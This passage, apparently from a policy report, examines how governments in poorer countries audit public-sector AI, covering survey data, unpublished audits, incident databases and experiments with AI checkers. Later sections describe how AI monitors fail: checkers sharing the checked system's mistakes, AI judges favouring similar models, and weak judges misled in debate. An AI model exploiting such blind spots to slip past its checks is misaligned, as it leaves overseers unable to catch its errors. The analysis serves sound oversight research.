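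The other fifth, about five countries, may not be auditing their AI either. The Bank counted service quality assessments and cost-benefit analyses as advanced methods alongside independent audits, so a government that only asked citizens whether they liked a chatbot could qualify. However, some governments may have no means of evaluating AI because they have hardly any.

With only 24 answers, a single government moves the figure by four percentage points. If the 24 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 60 to 90 per cent. But the governments that did not reply were probably weaker, so the true share may well be at the upper end.

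One agency also answered for each government, and a digital ministry may not know how the customs service checks its valuations or know about all the AI in use. The Bank cites a UNESCO survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, in which 44 per cent had used AI at work but only 9 per cent had received guidance on it. Respondents may also want to look competent to a lender, or needy enough to receive help.

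Low- and middle-income countries most often named data, budgets and talent as barriers to using AI. Most governments in the survey said training would do the most to help them adopt it responsibly. The Bank's list of 11 possible barriers included a lack of people to design AI and a lack of skill in using it. It left out a lack of staff who know the work well enough to tell when the AI is wrong, even though the Bank's own advice treats that knowledge as a separate skill. A customs service with many programmers but no one who can value goods could truthfully report no shortage of talent.

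A survey would reveal more if it asked each agency factual questions, such as when it last audited a system, how many cases the auditors checked, who worked out the right answers and what error rate they found. An agency that had never done an audit would have to leave the answers blank.

Rich countries have gaps too. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, 30 of 36 countries have at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but skills and organisational capacity remain uneven.

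### Laws on paper and laws in force

Almost all of the 121 economies in one World Bank database have a data protection law, and 43 require organisations to tell people when they are subject to an automated decision. In 2025 the Bank compared the laws, institutions and enforcement of 53 economies with the minimum it thinks a country needs. Every income group fell short on enforcement, even where the laws were strong. The data came from the regulators themselves, so the real gap may be wider.

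Rich countries can also have trouble enforcing penalties against foreign AI companies. Italy's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing people's data. Italy has not managed to enforce the fine, and Clearview has not deleted the data.

In low-income countries, 43 per cent of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budget was enough for complaints, investigations, hiring and training, compared with 15 per cent in high-income countries. Offices' usual wish for more money does not explain this difference. The Bank does not say how many authorities answered. There are only 25 low-income countries, so the 43 per cent could be as few as three authorities out of seven.

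Data protection authorities are also a rough stand-in for AI auditors, because a customs system that misprices pumps may break no privacy rule.

Some regulators in poorer countries do act. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises to identify them, and Senegal's regulator refused to let a company monitor its employees with facial recognition. Neither regulator had to test the software's accuracy, just as Ethiopia could ground the 737 MAX without redesigning it. But both decisions concerned private companies, and it may be harder to stop a system that belongs to the ministry that sets the regulator's budget.

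### Counting published audits

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Latin America's public sector alone had 234 known algorithms. The paper was published by the Eticas Foundation, the non-profit arm of a company that audits algorithms.

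They define an audit as a structured, independent assessment of a specific system that is in use or nearly in use. It must examine the training data, the model's behaviour or its effects, and document the findings. The definition excludes journalism, advocacy and ratings of how ready a country is for AI.

Dividing one number by the other would be wrong. The audits come from several regions, while the 234 algorithms come from one, and even the researchers who identified the algorithms could find little information on which were still running. Three of the audits, all in India, tested commercial face and speech recognition services, not government systems.

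The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe six published audits that roughly fit their strict definition. Three are the Indian audits, and the others cover a hospital tool in Brazil, a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Argentina and facial recognition in Buenos Aires. Adding more than a dozen shorter assessments by a Chilean university laboratory, and 13 by Eticas, would bring the total above 30.

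Galdon Clavell and Magaard's count seems to leave out medical research. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, but Qin and colleagues' comparison of 12 tuberculosis products in South Africa and Codlin and colleagues' test of a software update in Vietnam appear to meet the definition. The medical researchers tested products rather than a government's use of them, but so did the Indian auditors. The count is therefore better evidence of a lack of scrutiny in welfare and policing than in health, where a laboratory can supply the right answers and research funders are used to paying for tests.

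### An audit that nobody published

Eticas also audited two Latin American government systems, one for matching job seekers to vacancies and one for child welfare, but the audit reports were never published. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings without naming the countries.

The child-welfare system scores 3.9 million children, and local offices in pilot areas use the scores to decide which children to look at first. Its headline measure of accuracy was 0.94, meaning that, given one child who was later separated from their family and one who was not, the system would give the first child the higher score 94 per cent of the time.

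That sounds better than it is, because only about three children in 1,000 are separated. In a group of 100,000, the system would flag the 5,000 with the highest scores, including about 219 of the 300 children who were separated, and miss the other 81. A caseworker who took the headline figure to mean 94 per cent accuracy might wrongly ignore a child the system had not flagged.

Anyone with the records and some knowledge of statistics could have worked that out. They would have needed to know about child protection to see a deeper problem: the system predicted whether children would be separated from their families, not whether they would be harmed. Its developers chose separation because it was the easiest outcome to predict, but many children suffer serious harm without entering a programme that separates them from their families.

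Eticas delivered the report in March 2020 and does not know whether anyone acted on it. A count of published audits leaves out work like this. Eticas knows of these two reports only because it wrote them, and other auditors and governments may have other unpublished reports.

### Whether the shortage is of money or skill

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the gap is a funding problem, because "capacity follows funded demand". All their audits and assessments happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme paid for them. Small teams did the work on modest budgets and found significant problems in every system they examined. They also point to medicine, where journal editors decided in 2005 to publish only registered trials. Registrations on the main American register tripled within two years.

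Eticas has an interest in this conclusion. Its commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, as the paper discloses. Fixing a shortage of money would mean more paid work for auditors, while fixing a shortage of skill would mean years of training for civil servants.

The audits show that a funder can buy a good audit of a system in a poorer country, but not that the government could have done one itself, because Eticas supplied the auditors. Later in the paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint" and describe institutions without the mandate or staff to respond to a system's output. Both claims can be true if money can buy an audit but not the ability to act on it.

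Governments complained about both budgets and talent in the World Bank's survey, so it does not settle the matter. Case studies give more detail. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a large public education system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, and the other analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Both worked well enough in development but stalled before wide use.

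The photograph tool had its first data and an early model within two months, but getting approval and access to collect data in more schools took over six more months. Wider use of the tools also depended on money for maintenance, legal permission to share pupils' data, qualified people to review the results, and somewhere to refer the children. The researchers chose these two projects from their own work, so the projects show how such tools can stall but not how often. They also show oversight working, because internal reviewers set conditions before the speech tool could go further.

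Access can matter as much as money or skill. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access to it and published its method instead. In Buenos Aires, examiners got access to the facial recognition system only after civil-society groups went to court. The law limited the system to searching for people on a list of fugitives, but the examiners found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Comparing the searches with the list takes little expertise once someone has both.

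How quickly funding builds skill also depends on the job. The funding argument is fairly convincing for tuberculosis software, which a newly hired statistician could audit, but much less convincing for a customs service that has no valuers to train its recruits.

### Making evaluation a condition of funding

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to act first because regulators in most of these countries do not require audits. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI for development. As far as they know, none makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They ask funders to make five commitments:

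- Require independent evaluation from design through to use, in proportion to the system's power over people, and pay for it from the system's budget.
- Evaluate what the system does to people, with help from local experts and communities, and not only how the model performs.
- Add AI to the checks that funders already make on applicants and projects.
- Write publication into the contract before there are any findings to suppress.
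- Pay for test data and methods that work with any supplier's model.

They add that the people who do the evaluations should be based where the systems operate.

Audits might not need much money. If funders spent 3 per cent of the lower estimate on evaluation and each audit cost $100,000, they could pay for about 100 audits a year. The 3 per cent and the $100,000 are invented figures.

The commitment to publish may matter most. The child-welfare audit took place because an international institution that had funded the system asked for it, but the public learned nothing for six years. A publication clause is also easy to enforce, because anyone can check whether the report has appeared by the agreed date.

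Requiring an audit is not enough by itself, even where auditors are plentiful. New York City requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias every year, but fewer than 5 per cent of covered employers published an audit. A weak agency under pressure from a donor could also produce a report that nobody uses.

Donors also cannot set conditions on a system that a government buys on its own, as Ghana appears to have done with Publican AI. Governments could put the same conditions in their own procurement contracts, but would do so only if they wanted outsiders to check them. Donors that do pay for audits should let the agency's few experts work on them without leaving their jobs.

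### Why recorded failures are a poor measure of safety

Audits are rare, and the failures that become public may be a poor substitute for judging a country's AI. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, studied ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 to see whether administrations that handle more of their work digitally have fewer visible AI failures. The study measured visible failures by whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, had any entry for a country in a given year.

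When a country's online public services improved, it became less likely to have an incident on record the following year. An increase of 0.1 on the UN's 0-to-1 scale was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. Niu found no clear link between online services and incidents per person.

This is weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a link this strong 5 to 10 percent of the time. The UN updates its scale only every two years, so the study's 80 observations contain far fewer than 80 separate readings of it. The database also includes failures of companies' products, which may have little to do with a government's online services. None of the ten countries is a low-capacity state.

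Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish an administration that prevents failures from one that hides them or settles them internally, since both leave the same public record. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, and the Dutch benefits system both did harm for long periods with little public attention. Both countries rank among the world's most digitised.

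According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a failure enters a public database only if someone recognises that AI caused the harm, someone reports it, and the people who run the database find the report and decide that it fits their definition. Some failures are lost at each stage, and these losses compound.

Suppose one country has 100 failures a year. People recognise half of them and report 40 per cent of those, and half of the reports reach the database, which records ten failures. Another country has 400 failures, but people recognise only a tenth of them and report a quarter of those, and a tenth of the reports reach the database, which records one. The second country appears to have a tenth as many failures as the first when it has four times as many.

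Real databases are lopsided in this way. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on media reports in English. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), three countries account for 60 per cent of incidents in another database, AIAAIC, and developing countries have very little representation in either database.

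A customs system that accepted low prices for pumps would probably never appear in these databases. The importers who gained would keep quiet, and reporters would have no injured person to interview. The failures would become public only if the customs service audited the system and published the results. A government that starts publishing such audits will at first look worse than a neighbour that does not, and a donor that compared countries by their recorded failures would reward the neighbour.

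## Experiments on using AI to check AI

A customs service that has nobody to audit its AI system could pay for a general-purpose model from another company, give it a sample of declarations and invoices, and ask which valuations look wrong. If this worked well, the shortage of human auditors would matter much less.

### The case for an AI auditor

An AI checker could review the audit sample of 400 shipments overnight, a job that would take an officer 30 weeks, and could repeat the review after every update. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper. At that price per shipment, checking all 400 would cost about $120.

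Models can also be right when experts are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 50 unpublished physics problems, most of which would take a world expert up to a day to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for under $3 each. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had set those problems, the mistakes turned out to be in the physicists' own solutions.

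In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were about problems that no human reviewer had raised.

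But somebody has to decide which of a checker's objections are right. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody established how many were correct, apart from those about the planted errors. The 45 scientists spent about nine and a half minutes on each criticism. At that pace, an expert would need about eight hours to sort through the comments on one of Litvak's papers.

Knowing what to ask also helps. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports tests of several models on four published economics papers that contained errors. The economist who ran the tests had helped find or correct every error, and so was well placed to prompt the models. The paper warns that someone who only skimmed the transcripts might think the strongest model would have found the errors without help. A customs service without valuers would lack that knowledge when prompting a model.

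### Whether the checker misses the same errors

Suppose importers understate the price of 1,000 shipments, and the valuation system and the AI checker each miss 10 per cent of them. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, it misses ten of the 100 shipments the system missed, so 1 per cent of the frauds escape both. If both tend to miss the same shipments, and the checker misses 60 of those 100, then 6 per cent escape. The checker's own accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

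More generally, if each misses a share m of the errors,

share that escapes both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When 6 per cent escape, r is about 0.56.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges grade 39 models' answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for each model's accuracy. For example, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Meta model's, although the Meta model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become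 more alike as the models become more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. (The 60 per cent in the customs example is a different measure, of how often the checker fails when the system has failed.) More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

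An audit can miss most of a system's mistakes if the checker makes the same ones. In the earlier audit of 400 shipments, the system was wrong about 20, and officers whose mistakes were unrelated to the system's would have overlooked only two of them. An AI checker that shared 60 per cent of the system's mistakes would agree with it on 12 of the 20, and the auditor would have no reason to look at those shipments again.

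### What a panel of checkers adds

A service could hire several AI checkers instead of one. Three papers from 2026 measured how much independent evidence such panels provide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check labels for products sold online, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. All three calculate how many independent judges would be as informative as a panel of n judges, using the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the correlation between judges. The last column of the table applies the papers' correlations to the customs example, where the system and a single checker each miss 10 per cent.

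| Source | AI judges | Correlation between mistakes | Unrelated judges they are worth | Frauds that would escape both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 2.9% |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 4.2% |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 4.5% |

At these correlations, a second system would still catch more than half of what the valuation system missed, though an unrelated checker would catch nine-tenths. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families, so choosing a checker from another family would cut the share of frauds that go undetected from 5.8 to 4.1 per cent.

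These correlations come from language tasks, so they are only a rough guide to customs. Kohli also took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and some questions were ambiguous, so a few of the shared mistakes may have been reasonable readings. The price an importer paid is much less a matter of opinion. But a valuation system and its checker may both learn prices from the same catalogues and dishonest declarations, which could make their mistakes more alike.

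Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their mistakes had been unrelated, fewer than one such question would be expected. A majority vote of Kohli's judges did no better than the best single judge, although the panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its judges.

Litvak found a much larger gain from using several systems, because he counted an error as caught if any system spotted it. Together, the 11 systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one caught 71. A majority vote can discard an error that only one system noticed, whereas a pooled list keeps it. But a pooled list also includes every system's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. Seven errors escaped all 11 systems, although the chance of even one doing so would have been about one in 65 if the systems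 had missed errors independently.

A mediocre checker with different weaknesses from the machine it checks can therefore be better than an excellent one that shares them. If a customs officer misses 30 per cent of frauds, and those misses are unrelated to the machine's, 3 per cent would escape both, half as many as with the AI checker that misses 60 of the 100. This is a reason to keep some people checking by hand even after AI becomes more accurate than they are.

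### Whether AI helps people judge what they could not work out

An official who can't work out what a pump is worth might still be able to judge an argument about its price. In *debate*, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results on debate. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that debate improved accuracy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. A 2024 study found that, without that advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

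Newer experiments with people are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. In the 140 sessions where the person began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the person gave up the right answer about half the time.

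Carro and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 non-experts judging claims about little-known topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken idea of the topic, so accuracy began below 50 per cent. Debate raised it from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, and a single adviser did not help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by how confident each person was, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These are real gains, but accuracy of 58 or 65 per cent is still poor for an auditor.

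The single adviser in both studies was wrong half the time by design, which makes debate look better by comparison. In the experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), none of the methods tested for helping people judge did better than letting them consult a strong model that was free to give its own answer. Debate is probably most useful when the adviser has a side to defend, as a supplier's chatbot would when explaining the supplier's own valuations.

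Replacing the human judge with a cheap AI model gives mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model from Google, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Even without a debate, GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the human judges were after one. The topics were public knowledge that a model may have learned in training, unlike the price of second-hand pumps in one port.

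*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. The study paired strong AI models with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems, and added a critic that could object to a proposed answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. One round of criticism gave almost all the benefit, so an agency would not have to run a long debate.

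### Showing people the evidence instead of the verdict

The form of AI help matters as much as its quality. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by AI. The system was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, majority votes of people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the system 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and giving those people the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 per cent.

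People who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Two other papers report similar findings. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) links explanations written by a language model to poorer detection of AI errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but gave no clear gain when it was wrong.

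A customs auditor should therefore see the catalogue page and the bank payment that the checker found before she sees the checker's price. Even this kind of help may stop being useful as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues' participants improved with practice from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent without any help. By then, showing them the evidence no longer made a difference, and showing them the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence made them worse. The participants were online workers who could look things up on the web, so the results are weak evidence about frauds that leave no trace online.

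### What the state would still have to supply

AI can reduce the number of correct answers an auditor needs, up to a limit. A checker could price 10,000 shipments while officers price a random sample of a few hundred of them. The officers' prices would show how far off the checker tends to be, and the auditor could correct for it. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of correct answers needed by more than half. For the customs audit, officers would still have to price at least 200 shipments, which would take 15 weeks of an officer's time instead of 30. A more capable checker might reduce that number further, but the service would need correct answers to know that the checker was more capable.

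Experts also have to settle disputes. In the physics tests, a grader who relied on the original solutions would have marked correct answers wrong. Planting errors in old shipments of known value is an inexpensive way to test a checker, but whoever plants them must know how importers cheat. Litvak's first errors were so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and he had to write harder ones.

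The state also needs access to complete records. In all seven errors that none of Litvak's systems caught, he had deleted information from a paper. If a supplier left one port's records out of the files it handed over, an AI checker might well miss the gap. The customs service should therefore draw the sample from its own records and count the files.

The supplier should not choose the checker, and a different brand name does not guarantee a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A contract for a checker should name the underlying model. The service could also run the system and the checker on shipments of known value and count the mistakes they share.

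Finally, AI can make audits cheaper, but an official must still have the authority to act on the results, for example by suspending a supplier. J-PAL's *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits* reviews 20 randomised evaluations and one other study, mostly from poorer countries. Audits worked better where the institutions that enforced penalties were credible, and where auditors had reason to be honest.

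### The missing trial

There seems to be no published trial of a low-capacity agency using one AI system to audit another. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, which draws on consultations with 15 audit institutions, finds that their use of AI is at an early stage and that few pilots have become routine. IDI's *AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026 Announcement* (2026) describes a plan by IDI, which supports public auditors in developing countries, to bring together 75 auditors and technology specialists to build prototypes of general auditing tools. In a Nigerian trial, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, a language model gave second opinions to community health workers at two clinics, so the AI was checking people rather than another AI.

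An audit office could run a small but useful trial by planting errors in 400 old customs decisions whose correct values it knows, then randomly assigning its staff to review them alone, with an AI checker's verdicts, or with only the documents the checker found. Counting false alarms as well as errors caught would fill the largest gap in Litvak's results. The office could also run the checker without staff to see whether the staff add anything, and repeat the trial a year later to see whether they had learned to review decisions without it.
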